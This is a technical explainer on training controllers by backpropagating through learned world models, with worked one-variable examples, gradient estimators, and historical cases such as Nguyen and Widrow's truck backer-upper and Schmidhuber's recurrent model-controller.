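# Training a controller by backpropagating through a learned world model

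## The world model, the controller and the gradient

A controller is a rule for choosing actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel given the car's position, or how hard to push at each joint of a robot given its posture. One way to train a controller is to first learn a world model, a function that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and then use the derivatives of its predictions to improve the controller. Both functions are usually neural networks, which are differentiable. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains neural networks in general, can therefore compute how a small change in each of the controller's parameters would change the predicted outcome. Training then shifts every parameter in the direction that improves that outcome. The environment supplies only examples of what happened after each action, so it can be a physical machine or a physics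 program that returns no derivatives.

### The control problem

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses a numerical reward to improve controllers. At each time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, a list of numbers that contains everything relevant to what happens next, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities. The controller, often called the policy, takes the state and returns an action uₜ. The environment then moves to the next state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Training tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run. Many formulations multiply each reward by a discount factor, slightly below 1, once for every step it lies in the future. Some use a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. On real hardware the controller often has to work from an observation,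 a partial and noisy reading of the state, but the mathematics is easier to follow when the controller has the state itself.

In symbols, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ) and uₜ = π(sₜ, θ), where f is the environment's dynamics, π is the controller and θ is its parameters. Real controllers have very many parameters, but one is enough for an example.

Let the state be a single number, the distance of some object from a target, and let an action u move the object by half of u:

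s′ = s + 0.5u

The controller pushes the object back in proportion to its distance from the target, u = −θs. The object starts at s₀ = 1, and the cost is s₁² + s₂², the sum of the squared distances after one and two steps. At θ = 0.4, the first action is −0.4 and moves the object to 0.8, and the second is −0.32 and moves it to 0.64, so the cost is about 1.05. A stronger push would lower the cost, and θ = 2 is best because it puts the object on the target in one step. Training starts at θ = 0.4 and has to find that θ should increase, without being given the factor 0.5 that converts an action into movement.

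### Fitting the model and running the loop

"World model" has many meanings. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrow definition common in reinforcement learning: a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a predictor of the reward.

Fitting such a function is ordinary regression. The training data are transitions recorded while a controller runs in the environment, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An optimiser adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are close to the recorded next states. Heess, Wayne and colleagues call this "a purely supervised problem" in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*. Their network predicts the change in the state, and they add this to the old state. In *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*,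 Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025) have the network output the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and train it to make the recorded next states as probable as possible.

When a model runs on its own predictions, small errors at each step can carry it far from reality, a problem called compounding error. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a system for training humanoid robots, therefore fits its model on stretches of eight steps. The model starts from a recorded state and predicts each following step from its own previous prediction and the recorded action. The loss adds up the squared errors in state, reward and observation over all eight steps, plus a term for predicting whether the run ended, for instance because the robot fell.

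In the one-number example, the model has one unknown, the coefficient on the action. Least squares estimates it as the sum of u(s′ − s) over the recorded transitions, divided by the sum of u². The transition from 1 to 0.8 under the action −0.4 gives exactly 0.5. If the sensor reads the new state 0.006 too high, the estimate becomes 0.485, which is still close. But if the action had been only −0.01, the object would have moved to 0.995, the sensor would have shown 1.001, and the estimate would have been −0.1. That model fits its data perfectly but gets the sign of the action's effect wrong. The recorded actions must therefore vary enough to reveal their effect. Liao and colleagues add random noise to the controller's actions during data collection for a similar reason, to widen the range of actions on which they fit the model, though they treat the noise as optional.

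Training alternates between the world model and the controller. The current controller collects transitions and stores them in a replay buffer. The optimiser refits the world model to samples from the buffer, then freezes the model's weights and improves the controller against the frozen model. The new controller then collects more data. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026), another recent humanoid project, uses the same loop, with 4,096 simulated environments running in parallel to fill the buffer.

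The model's weights are frozen while the controller trains because the optimiser could otherwise maximise predicted reward most easily by making the model predict high rewards for everything. Data collection and model training are repeated because an improved controller visits states that the old one never reached, where the model has no data. Old transitions stay useful because, as Liao and colleagues note, the dynamics do not depend on the controller that collected the data. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts such alternating schemes with joint training of model and controller, which can produce compact representations suited to the behaviour but is somewhat less stable.

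### The gradient, forwards and backwards

To improve the controller, the computer first produces an imagined rollout, starting from a state in the buffer. At each step, the controller chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state. This repeats for a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. The predicted return is J = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_H), where r is the reward for reaching a state. The computer then finds dJ/dθ, the change in J per unit change in the controller's parameters θ.

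Start with the states. A small change in θ shifts the state at step t + 1 by two routes. The controller acts differently at step t because its parameters have changed. It also acts from a different place, because the state at step t has already shifted. Write xₜ for the sensitivity of the state to the parameters, dsₜ/dθ, and give letters to four derivatives:

- Aₜ, the derivative of the next state with respect to the current state;
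- Bₜ, the derivative of the next state with respect to the action;
- Kₜ, the derivative of the action with respect to the state;
- Pₜ, the derivative of the action with respect to the parameters.

When states and actions are lists of numbers these are matrices, known as Jacobians. The chain rule then gives

xₜ₊₁ = (Aₜ + BₜKₜ)xₜ + BₜPₜ, with x₀ = 0,

because the starting state does not depend on the controller. The gradient of the return weights each sensitivity by the slope of the reward at that state:

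dJ/dθ = r′(s₁)x₁ + r′(s₂)x₂ + … + r′(s_H)x_H.

Amigo and colleagues write the gradient in this forward form, as do Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023) in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*. The controller's derivatives K and P can be computed exactly because the controller is a known network. The environment affects the gradient through the states, A and B, and the method consists of replacing these three with substitutes from a learned model.

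In the example, A is 1, B is 0.5, K is −0.4 and P is −s, so A + BK is 0.8. The first sensitivity is x₁ = 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, and the second is x₂ = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.8. The cost at each step is s², which has slope 2s, so the derivative of the total cost is 2(0.8)(−0.5) + 2(0.64)(−0.8) = −1.824. Since this is negative, raising θ lowers the cost.

The same number comes out of a calculation that runs the other way. Let gₜ be the change in all the reward from step t onwards per unit shift in the state sₜ. At the last step this is only the slope of the final reward, g_H = r′(s_H). At earlier steps,

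gₜ = r′(sₜ) + gₜ₊₁(Aₜ + BₜKₜ),

since a shift in the state changes the reward there and also carries over into the next state. A change in the parameters at step t moves the next state by BₜPₜ, so the gradient is the sum of gₜ₊₁BₜPₜ over the steps from 0 to H − 1. With the cost in place of the reward, the example gives g₂ = 1.28 and g₁ = 1.6 + 1.28 × 0.8 = 2.624. The contributions are 2.624 × 0.5 × (−1) = −1.312 from the first action and 1.28 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.512 from the second, and they sum to −1.824.

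This backward pass is backpropagation through time. Both recursions add up the same products and differ only in the order of multiplication, but that order determines whether the method is practical. With a state of 100 numbers and a controller of 100,000 parameters, the forward recursion carries a table of ten million sensitivities from step to step, while the backward one carries 100 numbers. The backward recursion does require the computer to keep the whole rollout in memory until the backward pass has gone through it. Westenbroek and colleagues use the forward formula for analysis and recommend the backward one for computation. Many systems also add a critic, a learned estimate of the reward still to come, at the end of the rollout. The critic's slope is included in the starting value g_H to account for rewards beyond the horizon.

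### Two estimators of the same gradient

Differentiating the return through the dynamics gives the pathwise gradient, also called the first-order or reparameterised gradient. Most of reinforcement learning instead uses the likelihood-ratio gradient, also called REINFORCE, the score-function estimator or the zeroth-order gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) derives both.

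The likelihood-ratio estimator needs a controller that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on θ. The expected return is then an average over possible rollouts, weighted by their probabilities. Changing θ changes how probable each rollout is but not its return. Since the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, the gradient of the expected return is also an average over rollouts, of the return times the derivative of the rollout's log-probability. The log-probability is a sum of terms for the environment's transitions and terms for the controller's choices. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero. The gradient can therefore be estimated from sampled rollouts, their returns and the controller's own probabilities, so the environment can be a black box with discontinuities and the actions can be discrete.

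This generality makes the estimator less precise. It identifies good actions only through the correlation between random variations in the actions and the size of the whole return. Mohamed and colleagues show that every term in the return adds variance, including terms the parameter does not affect. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) bounds the variance by a quantity that grows with the horizon times the dimension of the problem and shrinks as the exploration noise increases. The bound does not depend on the steepness of the dynamics. Subtracting a baseline, a typical value of the return, removes much of the variance without changing the estimator's average.

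The pathwise estimator treats the randomness as an outside input. A random action becomes u = π(s, θ) + σε, where ε is a random draw that does not depend on θ and σ sets the size of the noise. With ε held fixed, the rollout is an ordinary function of θ, and the recursions above apply to it. The estimator needs informative derivatives of the dynamics and the reward. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so every pathwise sample is zero and the variance is zero, but the true gradient of the average is not. Contact between bodies produces similar near-jumps. Mohamed and colleagues report that the estimator's variance is bounded by the square of the function's steepest slope, whatever the number of parameters. Steep functions therefore remove the advantage of low variance, and long rollouts can too, because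 slopes multiply from step to step.

In the example, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the actions changes the true derivative, which has magnitude 1.8, only in the third decimal place. The likelihood-ratio estimate from a single rollout then has a standard deviation of about 14, or about 2.6 with the noise-free cost subtracted as a baseline. The pathwise estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so even with the baseline, the likelihood-ratio method needs more than two hundred rollouts to match a single pathwise one. The comparison favors the pathwise estimate because the problem is smooth and only two steps long.

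If the model has the wrong coefficient, −0.1, the pathwise estimates have low variance but cluster around a wrong value, and averaging more of them does not help. A likelihood-ratio gradient would be noisy but right on average if its rollouts came from the real environment. With rollouts from the same wrong model, it would still be noisy and would be wrong on average, because both methods then estimate the gradient of the model's return.

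### Two meanings of a faithful gradient

Suppose we have two learned models of the example, with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.1 instead of the true 0.5. The table shows what each model predicts at θ = 0.4, and how the true cost changes if an optimiser follows that model's derivative with a step size of 0.1.

| Coefficient on the action | Predicted s₁ and s₂ | Predicted cost | Derivative with respect to θ | θ after one step | True cost after the step |
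|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the environment) | 0.80, 0.64 | 1.05 | −1.824 | 0.582 | 0.755 |
| 0.4 | 0.84, 0.71 | 1.20 | −1.620 | 0.562 | 0.784 |
| −0.1 | 1.04, 1.08 | 2.25 | +0.658 | 0.334 | 1.175 |

A model's gradient can be faithful in the sense that it is close to the true gradient, or in the weaker sense that following it improves the controller. The first model's derivative is 11% too small, which may or may not count as close, but following it improves the controller almost as much as following the true derivative, because the error only makes the step slightly smaller. The second model's gradient is faithful in neither sense, and following it raises the cost from 1.05 to 1.175. With many parameters, the weaker sense requires that the model's gradient be less than 90 degrees from the true gradient and that the step be small.

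Training often needs only a model that gives the right direction for a correction. *Using Approximate Models in Robot Learning* (2019) gives the example of a car that has missed its line. Even a very inaccurate model of the car can be enough to determine that the wheel should turn clockwise rather than counterclockwise. The paper's algorithm evaluates a controller in a real trial and uses the model only to compute the derivative.

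A model that gives a useful direction at one value of θ may not do so at another, though. The model with 0.4 predicts zero cost at θ = 2.5, whereas the true optimum is at 2. Between these two values its derivative has the wrong sign, and an optimiser that follows it to convergence ends at a true cost of 0.066 instead of zero. Without refitting, the model with −0.1 drives θ down to −10, where it predicts a cost of zero and the true cost is 1,332. In this failure, called model exploitation, the optimiser improves the prediction by moving to where the prediction is wrong. Collecting new data and refitting the model is partly meant to prevent this. At θ = 0.334 the controller's first action is about −0.33, the object moves by −0.17 where the model predicts +0.03, and the next refit would correct the coefficient.

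A model with correct derivatives can still give an inaccurate gradient. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026), a successor to SuperMimic, gives a small counterexample. The true next state equals the action, and the model predicts the action plus one, so their Jacobians agree everywhere. With the controller u = θs, an initial state of 1 and θ = 1, the derivative of the second state with respect to θ is 2 in the environment and 3 in the model. The two differ because the model's rollout passes through a different first state, where the controller's derivative P is different. Errors in the Jacobians are a more obvious source of gradient error, and in unstable systems their effect grows with the horizon, as Westenbroek and colleagues work out for a linear system much like the one above.

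*On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition for the weaker sense that does not involve gradients. The true improvement from an update is at least the improvement the model predicts, minus the absolute errors in its estimates of the old and new controllers' returns. For the model with 0.4, the predicted improvement is 0.24 and the two errors are 0.15 and 0.18, so the lower bound is −0.09 and does not guarantee an improvement. The true improvement is 0.27. The bound is pessimistic here because the model overestimates the cost before and after the step by similar amounts. These errors largely cancel in the difference, so the model still correctly predicts that the new controller is better.

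Chen evaluates a trained system with two tests. The first correlates the model's derivatives with finite differences in the simulator. The second checks whether updating the controller changes the return in the simulator as the model predicts. The second test is closer to what training needs, but the first is better at locating a fault.

### Other uses of a world model

A learned model can help a controller without anyone differentiating through it. One long-standing use is to replace the environment as a source of training data. The model readily produces transitions, and another reinforcement learning algorithm learns from them as if they were real. Fröhlich and colleagues' general description of model-based learning allows any algorithm to update the policy. Among recent robot systems, Liao and colleagues cite RWM and RWM-U, which run PPO, a widely used algorithm with a likelihood-ratio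 gradient, on imagined rollouts. The model then has to predict well, but it need not be differentiable because its Jacobians are not used. The drawback is that the update has the variance of the likelihood-ratio estimator.

The other use is planning at run time. The computer uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes the new state and searches again. The search can work without gradients. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) distinguishes TD-MPC2, which trains one model on 80 tasks and picks actions using a sampling method and a learned value function, from PWM, which backpropagates through such a model to train a controller.

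The search can also use gradients, which makes planning easy to confuse with training a controller. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) backpropagate through a world model at test time to get the derivative with respect to the actions themselves. In the linear example, such a planner would search for u₀ and u₁ directly, find −2 and 0, and have to start again for a different s₀. Training a controller changes θ, which is then used for every starting state. Planning can adapt to a task that appears only at run time, but it requires computation before every action. A trained controller needs only one pass through a network for each action, because the heavy computation is done during training.

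## The truck backer-upper

Engineers were differentiating through chains of steps long before neural networks became popular. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a historical survey, traces gradient descent in multi-stage systems to the early 1960s. Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus and others used the calculus of variations, the mathematics of finding optimal paths, and started from known equations for the system. Paul Werbos extended the idea to learned models. In *Neurocontrol and Fuzzy Logic*, he dates the "backpropagation of utility" to his 1974 Harvard thesis. Utility here means what reinforcement learning calls reward. *Backpropagation Through Time* (Werbos, 1990) describes three components: a utility function that scores each state, a model network that predicts the next state, and an action network that chooses the actions. The derivatives of the total utility run backwards through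 all three, but only the action network's weights change.

Two other researchers reached similar designs in the late 1980s. In *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning* (1987), Munro considered a network that receives a single score for its response instead of the correct value for each output. A second network learns to predict that score from the input and the response, and its derivatives give the direction in which to change the response. In 1988 Michael Jordan used a similar method for robot arms, with a network that learned how the arm's joints determine the position of its hand. Both trained the second network on random pairs of inputs and outputs.

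By Werbos's count, the backpropagation of utility had four working examples by 1988: arm controllers by Jordan and Kawato, Werbos's own model of the US natural gas industry, and a simulated truck that learned to back up to a loading dock. Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow developed the truck example at Stanford, and it is the clearest of the four.

### The truck and its emulator

In *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems*, Nguyen and Widrow set a task that is also hard for people. A cab with a trailer starts somewhere in a yard, possibly jackknifed, and has to bring the back of the trailer squarely against a dock. It may only reverse, whereas a human driver would normally pull forward now and then to straighten out.

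Reversing is hard because it is unstable. Driving forwards pulls the trailer into line behind the cab, but reversing increases any angle between the two. In the usual equations for a car with a trailer hitched at its rear axle, a small angle grows about 2.7-fold for every trailer length of reversing with the front wheels straight. To swing the rear of the trailer to the left, the driver also has to steer right first, then turn back to follow the trailer round. A controller that tried to reduce its distance from the goal at every step would therefore get some of the most important moves wrong.

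The state consists of the angle of the cab, the angle of the trailer, and the x and y position of the middle of the trailer's rear edge. The action is a single steering signal between −1 (hard right) and +1 (hard left). At each step the truck reverses a small fixed distance with the steering held constant, so the controller does not choose a speed.

The world model, which Nguyen and Widrow call the emulator, is a network with five inputs (the four state variables and the steering signal), 25 hidden units and four outputs for the next state. If each unit also has a constant input, as was usual, the network has 254 weights. They backed the truck up with random steering signals through many different positions and angles, and trained the network to predict the recorded next states. They chose the network's size by trial and error because they had no theory for choosing it. They found that the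 emulator had to be nonlinear, because the angle between cab and trailer becomes too large for the approximation sin θ ≈ θ.

The emulator is small by today's standards, but the truck was easy to model in some ways. The "real" truck was a computer simulation with smooth equations, and Nguyen and Widrow assumed that its full state could be observed without noise.

### One approach as a single deep network

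The controller has 25 hidden units and one output, the steering signal. Nguyen and Widrow give the controller six state inputs in one passage, although they list only four state variables. Its weights start random. In each training run, the truck starts at a random position and reverses until it hits something. The number of steps K depends on the starting position.

The cost of a run depends only on where the trailer ends up:

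J = a₁(x_dock − x_trailer)² + a₂(y_dock − y_trailer)² + a₃(θ_trailer)²

The designer picks the constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ to set how much each kind of error matters. The objective leaves out the final angle of the cab because it does not matter.

To train the controller on this cost, Nguyen and Widrow unrolled the whole approach into one long network in which K copies of the controller alternate with K copies of the emulator. The controller and the emulator have two layers each, so the unrolled network has 4K layers, or 200 for an approach of 50 steps. All the controller copies share one set of weights.

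Backpropagating the error at the dock through the last copy of the emulator gives five derivatives of the final cost, one for each of the four state variables one step earlier and one for the steering signal. Backpropagating the steering derivative through the last copy of the controller then gives a change for each weight. The earlier steps follow the backward recursion for gₜ from the previous section. Only the final state has a cost, so r′(sₜ) is zero at every earlier step and the recursion reduces to gₜ = gₜ₊₁(Aₜ + BₜKₜ). The credit or blame assigned to an early steering signal therefore comes entirely through this chain of products.

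In principle, the program should add up the weight changes from all K copies and apply them after the run. Nguyen and Widrow applied each change as soon as they had computed it, which was simpler and made little difference because the individual changes were tiny.

The program backpropagates the error through the emulator, but it measures that error from the final position given by the truck's actual equations. The emulator therefore only has to supply the derivatives, which the truck itself cannot provide, and does not have to predict correctly where the truck will end up.

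### Sixteen lessons

Nguyen and Widrow divided training into 16 lessons, which progressed from easy to hard starting positions. In the first, the trailer stood about half a truck length from the dock and pointed at it, with the cab at a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way. In the last, the trailer's rear was one to two truck lengths away and up to one truck length to the side, and the cab and trailer shared a random angle of up to 90 degrees. Early lessons took about 1,000 backups each and the last few took 2,000, for a total of about 20,000. Training took several hours on a workstation.

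Nguyen and Widrow explain the lessons as a way to learn easy problems before difficult ones. The short early approaches probably also help because the error passes through only a few copies of the emulator, and the truck has less distance in which to jackknife before a half-trained controller can correct it.

Near the end of the last lesson, the root-mean-square error in the trailer's sideways position was about 3% of a truck length (45 centimetres for a 15-metre truck), and the error in its angle was about 7 degrees. There was no error in the x direction because each run stopped when the trailer reached the dock. The trained controller also succeeded from starting positions not used in training, including cab and trailer angles outside the training range, as long as the truck had enough room.

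In a second experiment, Nguyen and Widrow added the sum of the squared steering signals to the cost. At each step of the backward pass, the program therefore adds a term proportional to −uₜ to the error that reaches the controller's output. The new controller took a path with fewer sharp turns and ended slightly further from the target.

The experiment showed that an error measured only at the end of a manoeuvre could be backpropagated through a learned model over the whole manoeuvre to train a working controller. It gave less evidence about whether the task needed this method, because Nguyen and Widrow did not compare their controller with any other and left a comparison with an analytically derived controller to future work.

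### Two hidden units

In *A simplified neural network solution through problem decomposition*, Jenkins and Yuhas (1993) split the truck problem into subtasks by hand, worked out a control law for each and built these laws directly into a network. The resulting network had two hidden units and performed as well as the 25-unit controller that Nguyen and Widrow had trained from scratch.

The problem could be split into three rules. The first would choose the trailer's target angle from its distance to the dock's centre line. The second would choose the angle between cab and trailer that turns the trailer toward that target, and the third would choose the steering that produces this angle between cab and trailer. (This is one possible decomposition, not necessarily theirs.) Each rule is almost linear, so a network needs few units to represent all three.

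Nguyen and Widrow wrote that designing the controller without the learning process would have taken substantial human effort. Jenkins and Yuhas, however, describe their solution as very simple. The truck is therefore weak evidence that learning through a model could solve problems beyond hand design, and it is too easy a problem to serve as a benchmark for that ability.

Jenkins and Yuhas's two-unit controller is much weaker evidence against the method itself. They found their solution because they understood trucks, and their shortcut would not carry over to a system that nobody understands well enough to split up, which is the case the method is for. The existence of a two-unit solution also does not mean that gradient descent would find it from random weights. Nguyen and Widrow report that large hidden layers almost always got training past poor local minima, so some of the 25 units may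 have helped the search without being necessary for the final controller. The comparison also does not show how accurate the emulator's gradients were, because the hand-built controller did not use any.

### The distal teacher

That last question worried the method's proponents more than the size of the network did. Around 1990, Werbos noted that the past year had brought few reported successes, and he thought the biggest practical problem might be the difficulty of getting a good model. *Forward Models: Supervised Learning with a Distal Teacher*, which Jordan and David Rumelhart published in 1992, explains why a mediocre model can sometimes be enough.

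A teacher may be able to specify where a robot's hand should end up but not which joint commands will bring it there. Such a target is called distal because it is distant from what the learner controls. One approach is to learn the inverse directly by moving the arm at random, recording commands and hand positions, and training a network to map positions to commands. Vijayakumar's lecture *Learning with Distal Teachers (Forward and Inverse Models)* explains why this can fail. Several commands often reach the same position, and a network trained on all of them learns their average. For example, if an arm can reach a cup with its elbow bent either up or down, the network would output the average of the two, a straight arm, which overshoots the cup.

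Jordan and Rumelhart learn the forward direction instead, from command to outcome, which has only one answer. They then train the controller by sending errors back through this forward model. Call the target y*, the actual outcome y and the model's prediction ŷ. Three errors are available:

- the prediction error, y − ŷ, which trains the forward model;
- the performance error, y* − y, which measures how far the real outcome was from the target;
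- the predicted performance error, y* − ŷ, which measures how far the model expected to be from the target.

Either of the last two can train the controller. With the performance error, the change to a controller weight w is

Δw = η (∂u/∂w)ᵀ (∂ŷ/∂u)ᵀ (y* − y),

where η is the step size. The first factor comes from the controller, the second from the model and the third from the environment. If the real outcome hits the target, the third factor is zero and learning stops, whatever the model's derivatives are. If it misses, the third factor is not zero, and learning continues as long as the other two factors pass something on. An inaccurate model changes the route to the solution but not the solution itself. With the predicted performance error, learning stops when the model believes the target has been hit, and any error in the model ends up in the controller.

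The table shows how the results of imagined rollouts differ from those of the mixed method on the one-number system from the previous section, where s′ = s + 0.5u and u = −θs. The mixed method takes the states from the environment and only the Jacobians from the model.

| Model's coefficient on the action | States come from | Derivative at θ = 0.4 | Where θ ends up | True cost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
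| 0.5 (correct) | either | −1.824 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | the model | −1.620 | 2.5 | 0.066 |
| 0.4 | the environment | −1.480 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | the model | +0.658 | −10 | 1,332 |
| −0.1 | the environment | +0.396 | falls without limit | grows without limit |

With a coefficient of 0.4, the mixed method finds exactly the right controller even though the model is 20% off. Its first derivative is worse than the one from the imagined rollout, at 19% too small instead of 11%. The model underestimates the effect of an action, so its own rollout also overestimates the remaining distance, and the two errors partly cancel. Using real outcomes helps only near the end, when the measured distance goes to zero and the whole derivative therefore does too.

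The drawback is that every update needs a trial in the real environment. A controller that trains on predicted errors can practise in the model alone, whereas the truck had to make about 20,000 approaches. That was practical for a simulated truck but would not have been for a real one. Recent methods such as DMO and decoupled backpropagation again combine real states with a model's derivatives, and they run on fast simulators.

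### When an inaccurate model is not enough

The argument fails if the model's derivatives point the wrong way. In the last row of the table, the model has the wrong sign for the action's effect, so each correction pushes the object further from the target. Measuring the real outcome does not fix this, but it does reveal the failure, because the measured cost rises while the cost in an imagined rollout would fall.

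With several outputs, the model's derivatives can be partly wrong. For example, if a hand moves exactly as commanded in two dimensions but the model has the directions rotated by 30 degrees, small corrections still move the hand in a spiral towards the target. If the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, the hand spirals outwards. Learning can also stall short of the target if the model wrongly predicts that the action has no effect, because the derivative is then zero and the measured error doesn't change the controller.

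The exactness also depends on some controller being able to make the error zero. Suppose the cost for a single step from s = 1 also includes a penalty for effort, giving s₁² + 0.25u². The best action is then u = −1, which leaves the object at 0.5, halfway to the target. Training must balance the two terms, and the model's derivative determines how heavily the distance counts. With the coefficient of 0.4, the mixed method settles on u = −0.89. A pure imagined rollout happens to do better, with u = −0.98, again because its errors partly cancel.

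Vijayakumar suggests using such an effort term to choose among several commands that reach the same target, so the model's accuracy matters again in the cases where the designer most wants a penalty. Nguyen and Widrow's steering penalty had the same effect. Even without it, their truck did not reach zero error. A single small controller had to serve every starting position, and it traded sideways error against angle. Using the truck's real final position protected the controller from errors in the emulator's predictions, but the compromise still depended on the emulator's derivatives.

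A model can predict perfectly and still have useless derivatives. Brody pointed this out in 1991 for Jordan and Robert Jacobs's extension of forward modelling, in which the evaluation is delayed in time. The derivatives were useless because the model had learned from redundant inputs, meaning inputs that can be worked out from each other.

The one-number system has the same problem if all its data come from a fixed controller, u = −0.4s, because every recorded transition then satisfies s′ = 0.8s. The true model, s′ = s + 0.5u, fits these data perfectly, but so do s′ = 0.8s, in which the action does nothing, and s′ = 0.76s − 0.1u, in which the action moves the state in the opposite direction from the true one. More data from the same controller cannot distinguish the three models, and neither can testing their prediction error on such data. Brody added another internal model to remove the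 redundancy, which cut learning time by a factor of about 50 to 100 on cart-pole balancing, a standard task in which a moving cart keeps a pole upright. Nguyen and Widrow had avoided the problem by steering at random, since random steering cannot be predicted from the truck's position.

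## Schmidhuber's recurrent model and controller

Nguyen and Widrow's controller received the full state of the truck at every step, which few real machines can provide. A camera image, for example, shows where a falling pole is but not how fast it is falling, so a controller that reacts only to the current image lacks information it needs. Such tasks are non-Markovian, meaning that the current observation alone does not determine what happens next or which action is best. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* extended training through a learned model to these tasks by giving both the model and the controller a memory.

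### Why both networks need a memory

The state in the cart-pole task consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Hochreiter, a student who ran many of Schmidhuber's experiments, tabulates a run in which the velocities matter in his report *Implementierung und Anwendung eines ‘neuronalen’ Echtzeit-Lernalgorithmus für reaktive Umgebungen* (1990). At one step the pole leans at −0.152 radians, about 9 degrees, and is falling at 0.49 radians per second. Four steps later it leans at −0.154 radians and is rising at 0.47 radians per second, and the cart has moved 1.4 centimetres. A controller that receives only the cart's position and the pole's angle gets almost the same input both times and pushes equally hard, although the rising pole needs a gentler push. A model with the same inputs would learn to predict the average of the two outcomes, in which the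 pole barely moves.

Earlier observations supply the missing information, since two successive angles give the speed. A recurrent network can carry this information forward because the activations of its units at one step are part of its input at the next. The recursions for the gradient still hold, with the state sₜ now consisting of the observation and the activations of both networks.

The model's memory also carries part of the gradient. Hochreiter simulated the cart with Euler's method, which computes each new position from the old velocity and each new velocity from the old force. A force therefore changes the velocities after one step and the positions only after two. If the environment advances by one Euler step per action, the derivative of the next observed position with respect to the action is exactly zero, and the error signal from a fall can reach the action only through the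 model's memory. Hochreiter usually ran two Euler steps per action to avoid this.

### Pain as a predicted input

Schmidhuber's controller has ordinary input units and one or more "pain" units, whose desired value is zero at every step. The world model receives the controller's input and action and predicts the controller's whole next input, including the pain. Munro's second network predicted only the score, which is enough when a response affects the score immediately. If an action causes pain several steps later, the gradient has to pass back through the inputs in between, so the model must predict those as well.

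At each time step the program goes through four operations:

1. The controller computes an action from its current input and its own earlier activations.
2. The environment carries out the action and returns a new input, including any pain.
3. The model predicts this new input from the old input and the action.
4. The program changes the model's weights to reduce the prediction error, and the controller's weights to reduce the pain.

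Meanwhile, the program keeps the derivative of every unit in both networks with respect to every controller weight, and updates these derivatives with the forward recursion. The environment cannot supply the derivatives of the controller's real inputs, so the program uses the derivatives of the model's predictions of those inputs. For one pain unit, the change to a controller weight w is

Δw = α (c − r) ∂r̂/∂w,

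where α is the step size, c the desired pain, r the measured pain and r̂ the predicted pain.

The derivative ∂r̂/∂w sums contributions from many paths. The predicted pain depends on the latest action, which depends directly on w. It also depends on the latest input, which the model's previous prediction links to the action before it, and so on back to the start of the run. Other paths pass through the memories of the two networks. As with Jordan and Rumelhart's performance error, the controller stops changing when it receives no pain, even if the model is wrong.

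The forward recursion lets the program update the weights at every step without storing the run or waiting for it to end. However, the program must maintain a table of derivatives, which according to Hochreiter means storing about n³ numbers and doing about n⁴ operations per step for a network of n units. Ten units need about 1,000 numbers and 10,000 operations, and a hundred units need about a million numbers and a hundred million operations. The networks in these experiments had at most seven hidden units.

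### Training the model first, or both at once

Schmidhuber describes two training schedules. In the sequential version, the model first learns from random interactions, and then the controller learns while the model's weights stay fixed. The truck experiment used the same order. In the parallel version, both networks learn from the first step.

When the model and controller train in parallel, the model focuses on the situations the controller meets and can adapt if the environment changes. In sequential training, the model has to learn every combination of input and action, and Hochreiter points out that many are irrelevant or never occur. Sequential training fails if the environment changes much after the model is frozen.

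The main drawback of parallel training is that the controller learns from wrong gradients while the model is still inaccurate. The gradients would eventually become correct if the model's error always fell to zero. But the model also learns by gradient descent, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to its weights reduces its error although better weights exist. Schmidhuber offers no solution to this.

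The damage may be small, however. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, argues that it is enough if the inner product of the model's gradient and the true gradient tends to be positive, which is the weaker sense of a faithful gradient (an angle of less than 90 degrees). As evidence he describes a controller that moves a small simulated eye, with about 40 inputs, across an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The controller has about 30 steps to centre the eye on a chosen part of an object and rotate the eye correctly. The model was often wrong, since it could not predict exactly what the eye would find in places it had not yet looked at. Schmidhuber reports that the controller still learned correct movements, but he gives no success rate.

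A more persistent problem, which Schmidhuber calls deadlock, arises when the controller settles in a local minimum of a half-trained model. It then repeats the same action, so the model gets no data about the alternatives. This is the fixed-controller problem that Brody raised, except that here training produces the fixed controller. The model can also forget old situations when the controller moves into new ones, because training on the new data overwrites the weights that described them. For these reasons Schmidhuber considers the sequential version safer.

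He addresses deadlock by making the actions random. The controller outputs a mean μ and a learned spread σ, and the action is μ + σz, where z is a random draw. The derivative of the action with respect to a weight is then ∂μ/∂w + z ∂σ/∂w, which is the pathwise estimator. Hochreiter reports that in many experiments the parallel version worked only after this change. He also had to make the controller's step size at least 5 times, and usually 10 times, smaller than the model's. Otherwise the early, wrong gradients drove the controller's weights to large values from which it recovered very slowly.

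### The flip-flop

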